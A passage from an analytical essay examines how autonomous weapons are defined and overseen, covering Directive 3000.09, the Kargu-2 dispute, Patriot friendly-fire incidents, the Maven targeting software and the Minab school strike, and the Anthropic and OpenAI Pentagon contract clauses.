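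Work also argues that close supervision can be impractical. The CBU-105's 40 munitions attack within seconds of release, so approving each attack would take 40 operators. If a rule required this, commanders might switch to unguided weapons, which the directive does not cover, and kill more bystanders. Having a person check each target does not always prevent mistakes either. According to an analysis that Work cites, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors.

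This defence is convincing for the CBU-105 and for homing missiles that crews fire at a known target, but less convincing for weapons that search. A homing weapon precisely hits the object it has selected, even if that object is the wrong one. The comparison with 1940s bombing also favours search weapons, because a commander today could often use a guided weapon against a target someone has identified, or wait until someone has found one.

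LOCAAS worked in tests, but the military never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. A data link could have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

Work's proposed principles for using such weapons therefore include limits on area and time. But under them, human judgment is sufficient whenever the machine's selection is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". A commander who sent LOCAAS to search 62 square miles would have made such a decision. Gubrud objects that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous.

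## Autonomous modes and vetoes that come too late

Some weapons already have software that can choose their targets, but their owners class them as semi-autonomous because they intend to leave that choice to an operator. The classification depends on keeping to that intention, and someone could later decide to let the software choose.

Removing the restraint can take a lot of work or very little. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone from the American company AeroVironment, could chase a target after the radio link failed, but only if an operator had selected that target. Just Security reports that operators largely flew the drone themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. To make that drone autonomous, engineers would have had to add software that picks targets. The Altius can reportedly already carry out a whole mission, so someone would only have to remove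 the step where it waits for an operator's approval.

Just Security attributes the Altius's restraint to both its design and its operating procedures. It matters which contributes more, because a crew can ignore a procedure but may be unable to get around a software lock.

### What separates the modes

The simplest barrier between two modes of a weapon is a setting that a crew member can change in seconds. There is often a good reason to change it, such as when a Phalanx operator faces more missiles than a person can follow. A commander can forbid the autonomous setting, but the crew can still select it. If the weapon doesn't record the change, the crew may be the only people who know it happened.

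Programmers working for the manufacturer or the armed forces can use a software update to add or delete an approval step across a whole fleet at once, without touching the hardware. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that weapons using AI can be reprogrammed rapidly, partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour, but this capability also makes it easier to remove a restraint.

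A lost radio link can also change the mode. Suppose a drone needs its operator's approval for each target while the link works. Its programmers have to decide in advance what it does when jamming cuts the link. It could fly home, continue towards the last target the operator selected, or look for a target itself. If they choose the third option, an enemy can make the drone autonomous by jamming the link, and the operator can do the same by turning off the radio. Where jamming is heavy, a drone that needs approval on the test range might choose its own targets on most real missions.

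### The Kargu-2 and the V2U

The best-known dispute about a weapon's mode concerns the Kargu-2, a small exploding quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described a 2020 offensive by the government in Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

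The panel's text supports a weaker claim than the reports in some news outlets that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. The word "or" in the text leaves open which weapon carried out any particular attack, and a drone that doesn't need a data link may still have one. The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Government forces were also using howitzers and rocket launchers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to the drones.

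The panel had little need to settle the question, because it was monitoring an arms embargo. It listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations, and the delivery would have been a violation whichever mode the drone was used in. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, notes that the panel gathered most of its evidence remotely because of the fighting and the pandemic. It argues that the panel could hardly have established that the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio traffic. Even radio silence would show only that nobody was guiding the drone at that moment, since an operator could have marked the target earlier.

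The Turkish denials leave similar gaps. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an attack involved an operator "pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, argued that the Turkish military's clear procedure for giving the final order ruled out autonomous attacks. But an operator might press a button to approve one target or to send a drone to find its own. Turkish procedures also did not necessarily bind whoever was using the drones in Libya.

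STM has since advertised the autonomy that it once played down. In STM (2026), an announcement about a Turkish military exercise in May, Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargu drones under a single operator. The company says its software lets drones in a swarm distinguish people from vehicles and attack accordingly. The announcement is weak evidence about Libya, because STM had six years to improve the software. A human may also have chosen the targets, since the announcement calls them "designated" and Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* describes drones attacking three assigned targets on a single command. STM had a reason to emphasise the button in 2021 and the autonomy in 2026, and both descriptions could fit much the same machine.

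Specialists read the panel's report differently. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 Verge article that quotes two of them. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report strongly implied that the drones had used machine learning to identify targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

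The evidence on Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, is also unsettled. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Investigators who establish from wreckage that a drone had no radio receiver can conclude that nobody approved its target in flight, but finding a receiver wouldn't tell them whether anyone used it.

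### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector examining a drone with two modes would find that both use the same camera, processor and warhead. The inspector could cut the radio link during a test and watch what the drone did, but the result would apply only to the software installed that day. To learn more, the inspector would need to read the code, check that drones at the front ran the same version, and see records of their missions.

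Governments have a legitimate reason to refuse to share a weapon's code, because code that shows how the weapon recognises tanks also shows an enemy how to disguise them. An armed force can check its own weapons much more easily, so an internal rule about modes is more practical than an international one.

Some restraints are also easier to verify than others. A crew can break an order without leaving a trace, but to remove a software lock someone has to change the software, which a well-designed system would record. If a drone has no onboard computer that can recognise targets, someone has to rebuild it before it can choose them.

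Intended use is still worth considering, because an update could add target-selection software to almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor. If a rule classed all these drones as autonomous, reviewers would spend much of their time on ones that operators fly by hand. A fairer rule would let owners rely on intended use but require evidence of what enforces it.

### How far the US directive closes the gap

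The Pentagon's directive requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless they are exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover. A semi-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification needs review, as a new one would. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must check whether software changes have created new "operating states".

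On paper, these rules cover a switch that crews are meant to use and an update that adds an autonomous mode. They should also cover a drone that looks for its own targets when it loses its link, since engineers wrote and tested that fallback and it is hard to argue that nobody intended it.

The rules deal less well with dormant software. Suppose a drone's code includes a routine for selecting targets, but the operator's screen has no command to start it. Because its owner doesn't intend the drone to be autonomous in any mode, it can enter service as semi-autonomous. The rules require a review only when someone decides to enable the routine. That is most likely during a war, when commanders have the least patience for a review and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it.

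Outsiders also cannot tell whether the rules work. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. An official who was asked about this at a January 2023 briefing gave much the same answer as the spokesperson. The Pentagon may have good reasons to keep a weapon's details secret, but it could publish the number of reviews and refusals each year without naming any weapon.

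The directive's restrictions on use apply to American commanders but not to a foreign buyer's crews, who follow their own government's rules. The same problem affects the Kargu, which STM says it has exported to 15 countries. Even an accurate account of how Turkey operates the drone would reveal little about how those buyers use it.

### Seconds to object

Operator-supervised weapons attack unless someone stops them, and the US directive exempts some of them from senior review. Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon that people can stop is not autonomous at all. A developer therefore benefits under either rule from providing a veto, whether or not anyone could use it in time.

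The US definition requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time and does not define what level of damage is unacceptable.

For a gun defending a ship, the time available is simple to calculate:

Time to decide = (detection distance − distance at which the gun must fire) ÷ missile speed

Suppose the gun's radar detects a missile 8 km away and the gun must open fire when the missile is 2 km away. An alert operator needs two seconds to notice the warning, five to understand it and one to act, or eight in total. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the operator's time to intervene runs out.

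| Missile speed | Time to decide | Operator's margin | If the gun needs approval | If the operator has only a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 20 s | 12 s | Operator can approve in time | Operator can object in time |
| 600 m/s | 10 s | 2 s | Operator can just approve in time | Operator can just object in time |
| 900 m/s | 6.7 s | None (1.3 s too late) | Gun does not fire in time | Gun fires before the operator can object |

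An operator needs as long to veto a shot as to approve one, because the hard part is working out what the detected object is. The only difference is that when time runs out, a gun that needs approval holds its fire, while a gun subject to veto shoots. Against the fastest missile in the table, the operator cannot veto the first shot in time, so the supervised gun fires it just as an unsupervised one would.

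A slower missile doesn't guarantee a useful veto either. If four missiles approach together at 300 m/s, an operator who needs eight seconds for each can assess only two before the gun must fire. If the operator is looking at another screen and takes six seconds to notice the warning instead of two, the total rises to 12 seconds, which leaves no margin at 600 m/s.

The veto can still prevent later mistakes. If a malfunctioning gun fires at a new target every three seconds and the operator stops it eight seconds after the first shot, it will have fired at three targets but not a fourth. If the targets are a flight of friendly aircraft, stopping the gun could protect the remaining crews, though it would be too late for the first. A developer could argue that the design meets the US definition because it prevents unacceptable damage overall.

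### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervision can also fail when operators have more than a few seconds, as it did when US Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were under attack.

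According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, several times as long as the operator in the example needs, but they had little information that could have corrected the computer. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that a headquarters would have had. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, and the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

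A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew chose to fire. The loss of the Navy F-18 on 2 April, which killed the pilot, is closer to a failed veto. People could object while the launchers were on standby, but not after an officer readied them. The system was in automatic mode and launched a missile before anyone had decided to attack.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators a larger role, with changes to the software, displays and training.

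When friendly sorties far outnumber missile attacks, even a small error rate can be dangerous. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms in a war like that one, compared with nine real attacks. At one in 1,000, it would produce 41, and more than four-fifths of its alarms would be false. An operator taught to trust the system would have no obvious reason to hesitate over any of them.

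### The case for letting the machine fire first

The first argument for supervised automatic weapons is that people can die when a weapon doesn't fire. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had left it on standby and it never fired. Requiring a person to recognise and approve each target would make such losses more likely, and would make the gun useless against the fastest missile in the example.

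People can also control the gun before an attack, when they have time to think. A captain can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions the gun may cover and how fast an object must be moving before the gun engages it. Those decisions may protect bystanders better than an operator with six seconds to study a dot on a screen, if the ship is far from other traffic. They are less reliable near an airport or a busy air base. A minimum speed, for example, cannot reliably distinguish aircraft from missiles, because some anti-ship missiles fly no faster than a jet.

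Even critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. It argued that its proposed rules were consistent with that practice, but it was concerned that armed forces wanted to use such weapons for longer, over larger areas and in cities.

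This is a good reason to exempt a ship's gun from a requirement for human approval, but a weaker reason to exempt the gun's design from senior review, which happens long before any missile is in the air and doesn't reduce the crew's reaction time. Reviewers could check how the system classifies aircraft and whether the operator's screen would reveal a false alarm, which were two of the problems in the Tornado case. The US exemption's limit to materiel would not have helped the Tornado's crew, because an aircraft counts as materiel even with people inside.

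The crew-safety argument is even weaker for the exemption the Pentagon added in 2023 for weapons defending drones and uncrewed vessels. If such a weapon waits for approval and reacts too late, the military may lose an expensive machine, and perhaps a mission that other troops depend on, but no one is on board. Firing too early at a misidentified aircraft or boat could still kill the people inside.

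## Targeting software that is not counted as a weapon

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode finds, chooses and shoots at targets by itself, so officials have one machine to classify. In a large air campaign, separate systems usually do these jobs. One program might search satellite images for missile launchers and rank what it finds. Another might propose an aircraft or missile for each target. An officer would then click to approve, and a cruise missile would fly to the coordinates.

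No part of this chain both selects and engages a target. The first program arguably selects targets but cannot attack them, and the missile attacks a target it did not select. The US directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to either program. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes the traditional view behind this approach, in which destructive power is a property of the weapon and people decide when and how to use it.

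If the armed force removes the officer, the software chooses the target and orders the attack. The missile still only flies to coordinates, so an official who assessed it alone would find nothing autonomous about it. It would not clearly be semi-autonomous either, because no person selected its target. The official could avoid this odd result by treating the missile and the software as one weapon system.

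The definition that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 handles this case better because it covers weapons and other technology "operating together". The software and the missile would jointly meet this definition if they operated without the officer and the attack killed someone, but they would probably still fall outside it with the officer involved.

### What Maven does at each step

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project until employees protested, and the data company Palantir later became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software using public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

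| Step | What Maven does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite or drone images with a yellow box | Checks the label |
| Select | Puts the detection on a map with other intelligence | Chooses it as a target |
| Assign a weapon | Ranks the available options by, for example, distance, fuel and time to strike | Picks one |
| Strike | Provides the controls for ordering the strike | Orders it |
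| Assess | Shows sensor images of the result | Judges the damage |

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning it recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It also helps prioritize targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has powered Maven's language features, which let users ask questions in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Separate computer-vision models produce the yellow boxes.

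In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but this comparison shows only that fewer people did the work.

A rough calculation suggests that people may also be doing less analysis. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, 2,000 people would do as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people using Maven would do a third as much, even if the software gathered all their data. The figures come from different settings, and not everyone in the 2003 cell was an analyst. But if they are roughly right, the software must now do some of the analysis, or the staff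 must do less of it for each target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many teams could work at once. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites.

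On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Munitions experts identified the remnants as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in the war.

In the most authoritative published finding, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States had acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander without adequately verifying it. It considered this worse than negligence because those responsible knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a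 civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but did not accept responsibility and called the site an active military base. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. KEYT reports that, according to lawmakers, an outside officer submitted a first report in April and Cooper's command had held on to it since.

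Most of what is publicly known about how the school became a target therefore comes from press accounts. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that people briefed on the preliminary inquiry thought human error was the likely cause. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019. The analyst's tool was not connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached the people planning the strike.

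In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI in the strike. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the reporting, says the internal investigation found that the causes included outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some retellings put more of the blame on AI. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) names only AI, but the article also lists old intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts.

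Other sources blame people, as Semafor does in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The two explanations are compatible, because an out-of-date record could have led Maven to recommend the site and a person to approve it. Semafor notes that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old and new satellite photos, would have had little reason to doubt the target. A Global Security Review commentary stresses that people validated the strike using imagery and intelligence. If those materials were also out of date, human approval did little to guard against error, much as the voice check in Gaza could not show whether a man was a militant.

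The companies and the Pentagon have each defended the process without explaining what happened in this strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026). Cooper has said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. But his command declined to say whether AI had a role at Minab, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

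Some reports treat Claude as the system that chose the targets. The Decoder, for example, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) objects that Claude is only one part of Maven, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently did not play a decisive role. CSIS's account of Maven's design makes a limited role more plausible, but only the mission's records could show what Claude did that day.

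Those records may not exist. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson claimed that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. More than 120 House Democrats have asked whether Maven identified the school. TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties* quotes their follow-up question, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Without such records, even a sincere "yes" would reveal little about how much the person contributed.

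On the reported facts, no autonomous weapon struck the school. The missile flew to coordinates that officers had created, and Maven at most recommended the target, so the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 would not have applied. They might not have helped anyway, because the fault was apparently in a database, and outdated information can mislead people as easily as software. Better-connected software might even have prevented the strike by showing planners the 2019 note.

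### The unreleased targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's approach to human approval may already be changing. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reported this on 25 June. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

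The disputed passage reportedly concerns a possible shift from actions that people start to actions that AI starts under human control. SoftwareSeni interprets this as a move from approving each attack in advance to supervising attacks and vetoing them, sometimes with only seconds to do so. That interpretation may go too far, because the same post describes commanders supervising AI-generated target recommendations, and a program that recommends a target has not started an attack. Without the full text, outsiders also cannot tell whether the passage authorises the shift or only predicts it.

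Maven already handles most of the targeting steps. If it could order a strike unless someone objected, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop, and the whole chain would work like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The armed forces could make that change without modifying any missiles, so officials who applied the directive only to munitions would have nothing new to review.

### The CSIS proposal

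Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the think tank CSIS want the Pentagon's update of the directive to close this gap. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". They argue that this follows the directive's own logic, which classifies a system by what it does, not what it is made of. In the same paper, they urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now so that it can keep pace with Russia.

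Bondar and Mande's definition would not cover software that only recommends, because a person must still act before anything is attacked. But they also write that, with this definition, the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A recommendation can lead to a kill, so this description is much broader than the definition it is meant to explain. The table applies the definition and the description to simple cases.

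| System | Proposed definition | Broader description |
|---|---|---|
| Software that chooses targets and orders drones to attack them | Covered | Covered |
| The same software, set to wait for approval | Probably covered, because it can attack without approval | Covered |
| Software that ranks targets but cannot order an attack | Not covered | Covered |
| A program that plans refuelling for strike aircraft | Not covered | Arguably covered |
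| A database that lists a school as a naval base | Not covered | Probably not, since it is not an agent |

Maven belongs in the third row of the table if the software cannot send an order until a person approves it, and in the second if an administrator can turn off that approval step. The public demonstrations show a person ordering the strike, but not what the software could do with different settings.

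One objection to a wider definition is that the law of war already applies to attacks planned with decision-support software. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after Minab that the US military must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, a duty that does not depend on which tools it uses. The UN mission likewise based its finding on what US forces knew and failed to check, without needing to decide whether any system was autonomous. In Task & Purpose, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, and argues that what matters is whether people keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

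This objection is right about who is responsible for an attack, but assigning responsibility afterwards does less to prevent the next one. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission published its findings more than six months after the strike, after writing to Washington three times without a reply. The directive's reviews, by contrast, are supposed to find problems before anyone uses a system in war. Deptula's distinction is also hard to apply when software supplies the target, the evidence for it and the choice of weapon, and the person has no other information.

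A second objection is that a wide definition could cover ordinary planning tools. Maven includes a feature that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and CSIS estimates that the whole system has about 80,000 users. If the Pentagon treated the whole system as one autonomous weapon, senior officials might have to review updates to a document library. Developers could avoid that by moving the target-ranking feature into a separate program, which would split the kill chain again.

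The proposed definition mostly avoids this problem because it requires the software to be able to engage targets. The broader description does not avoid it, unless "agent" has a narrow meaning that Bondar and Mande never give it. But the proposed definition leaves out the software most like Maven as the Pentagon describes it, where a person approves every strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because the AI is part of a larger targeting system of people and technology. According to press accounts of Minab, that system included an old database, an analyst's unread note and a depleted staff, none of which would be an autonomous weapon under either wording.

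## Contracts that borrow the government's definition

An AI company can limit by contract how an armed force uses its model, even where no directive or treaty does so. The contract must then define autonomy itself or borrow a definition. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model has been part of Maven, lost its Pentagon contracts after insisting on its own limit. OpenAI signed an agreement whose weapons clause depends on the Pentagon's rules.

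### The limit Anthropic wanted

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits through its software and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time.

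In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept these two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI models were too unreliable to power them.

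Common Dreams reported that on the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied wanting "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Both sides publicly opposed roughly the same thing, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might come from what each meant by "autonomous". Even switching a weapon on and walking away could count as human involvement in a sense.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more in private. In emails described in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called Anthropic's limits "just not workable". Amodei replied that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that a late compromise came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

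They also disagreed about missile defence. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic called it "patently false" that officials would need its permission to intercept missiles, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The company said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. A written exception agreed in advance would avoid the absurdity of requiring a phone call during a missile attack.

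### From the deadline to the courts

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March, yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

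Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet a definition that concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on regulation. Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company uses training to shape how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon would need new versions.

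The California ruling makes it harder to punish a company for talking about its limits on use, but insisting on those limits is riskier after the Washington ruling. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on use. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

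The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Neither ruling depended on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

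### What OpenAI's clause forbids

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Trump's order, lists a red line against using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract language on the same page is much narrower.

The clause begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. Such use must be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The first condition adds nothing to "lawful purposes", and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The protocols could limit use, but the clause doesn't name any.

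The next clause, on weapons, prohibits only what another rule already prohibits. The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The restriction in OpenAI's contract might forbid very little. Directive 3000.09 allows approved autonomous weapons to attack without an operator, so the Pentagon could argue that no policy "requires human control" of them and that OpenAI's model may direct them. OpenAI could reply that the human judgment the directive requires is a form of human control, but the contract language it published defines neither term.

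The word "independently" creates another loophole. If an officer taps "approve" before each strike, the Pentagon can say that the model isn't directing anything independently. The clause also bars the model from "assuming" other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same authorities. A nominal approver would satisfy this restriction too, since the human still formally makes the decision.

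The final sentence cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This requirement limits how the Pentagon prepares such systems but presupposes that it may use AI in them.

Outsiders normally cannot enforce the directive, but the clause still gives OpenAI some recourse. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, which would include using the model in a way that violated the Pentagon's own rules on human control.

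The two sides wrote a more specific limit on surveillance than on weapons. On 2 March they added wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and specified that this covers the use of personal data bought from companies. They did not announce any change to the weapons clause.

### If the Pentagon changes the policy

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The White House has since ordered a revision of the directive.

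Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published words don't freeze the law. A contract can make another document part of its own terms, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, but they argue that the sentence citing the directive merely describes it. One could instead read "must undergo" as a binding promise. Even then, the date applies only to the testing requirement, and the phrase about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

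They also point out that courts usually read a contract's reference to applicable law as including later changes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" statutes, and the Supreme Court took this to include future ones. Companies can avoid this by adding a freezing clause, which states that only the rules in force at signing apply. OpenAI's published text has no such clause.

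Howard and Versweyveld go further and doubt that a freezing clause would bind the US government, because a contract can't stop Congress from legislating. That part of their argument is less convincing. In one of their main cases, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life, but Congress then banned free passes, which made it illegal to keep the promise. A looser weapons policy would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to keep a stricter promise to a supplier. And although the savings banks in *Winstar* could not stop the law from changing, the Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with them.

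### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the clause. It provides its models only through the cloud, has security-cleared staff working with the government, and runs its own safety software, including classifiers it can update to check for prohibited uses. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow.

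This would keep OpenAI's model out of a drone that has to work without a radio link. It would not by itself stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending orders to drones that have a link. The classifiers might catch that, and they give OpenAI far more visibility than Anthropic had. But a classifier cannot detect from a request to rank 40 buildings whether an officer will study each one for ten minutes or approve them all with little review. OpenAI's staff could find out only if the Pentagon let them watch the officer work.

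### One system under three kinds of clause

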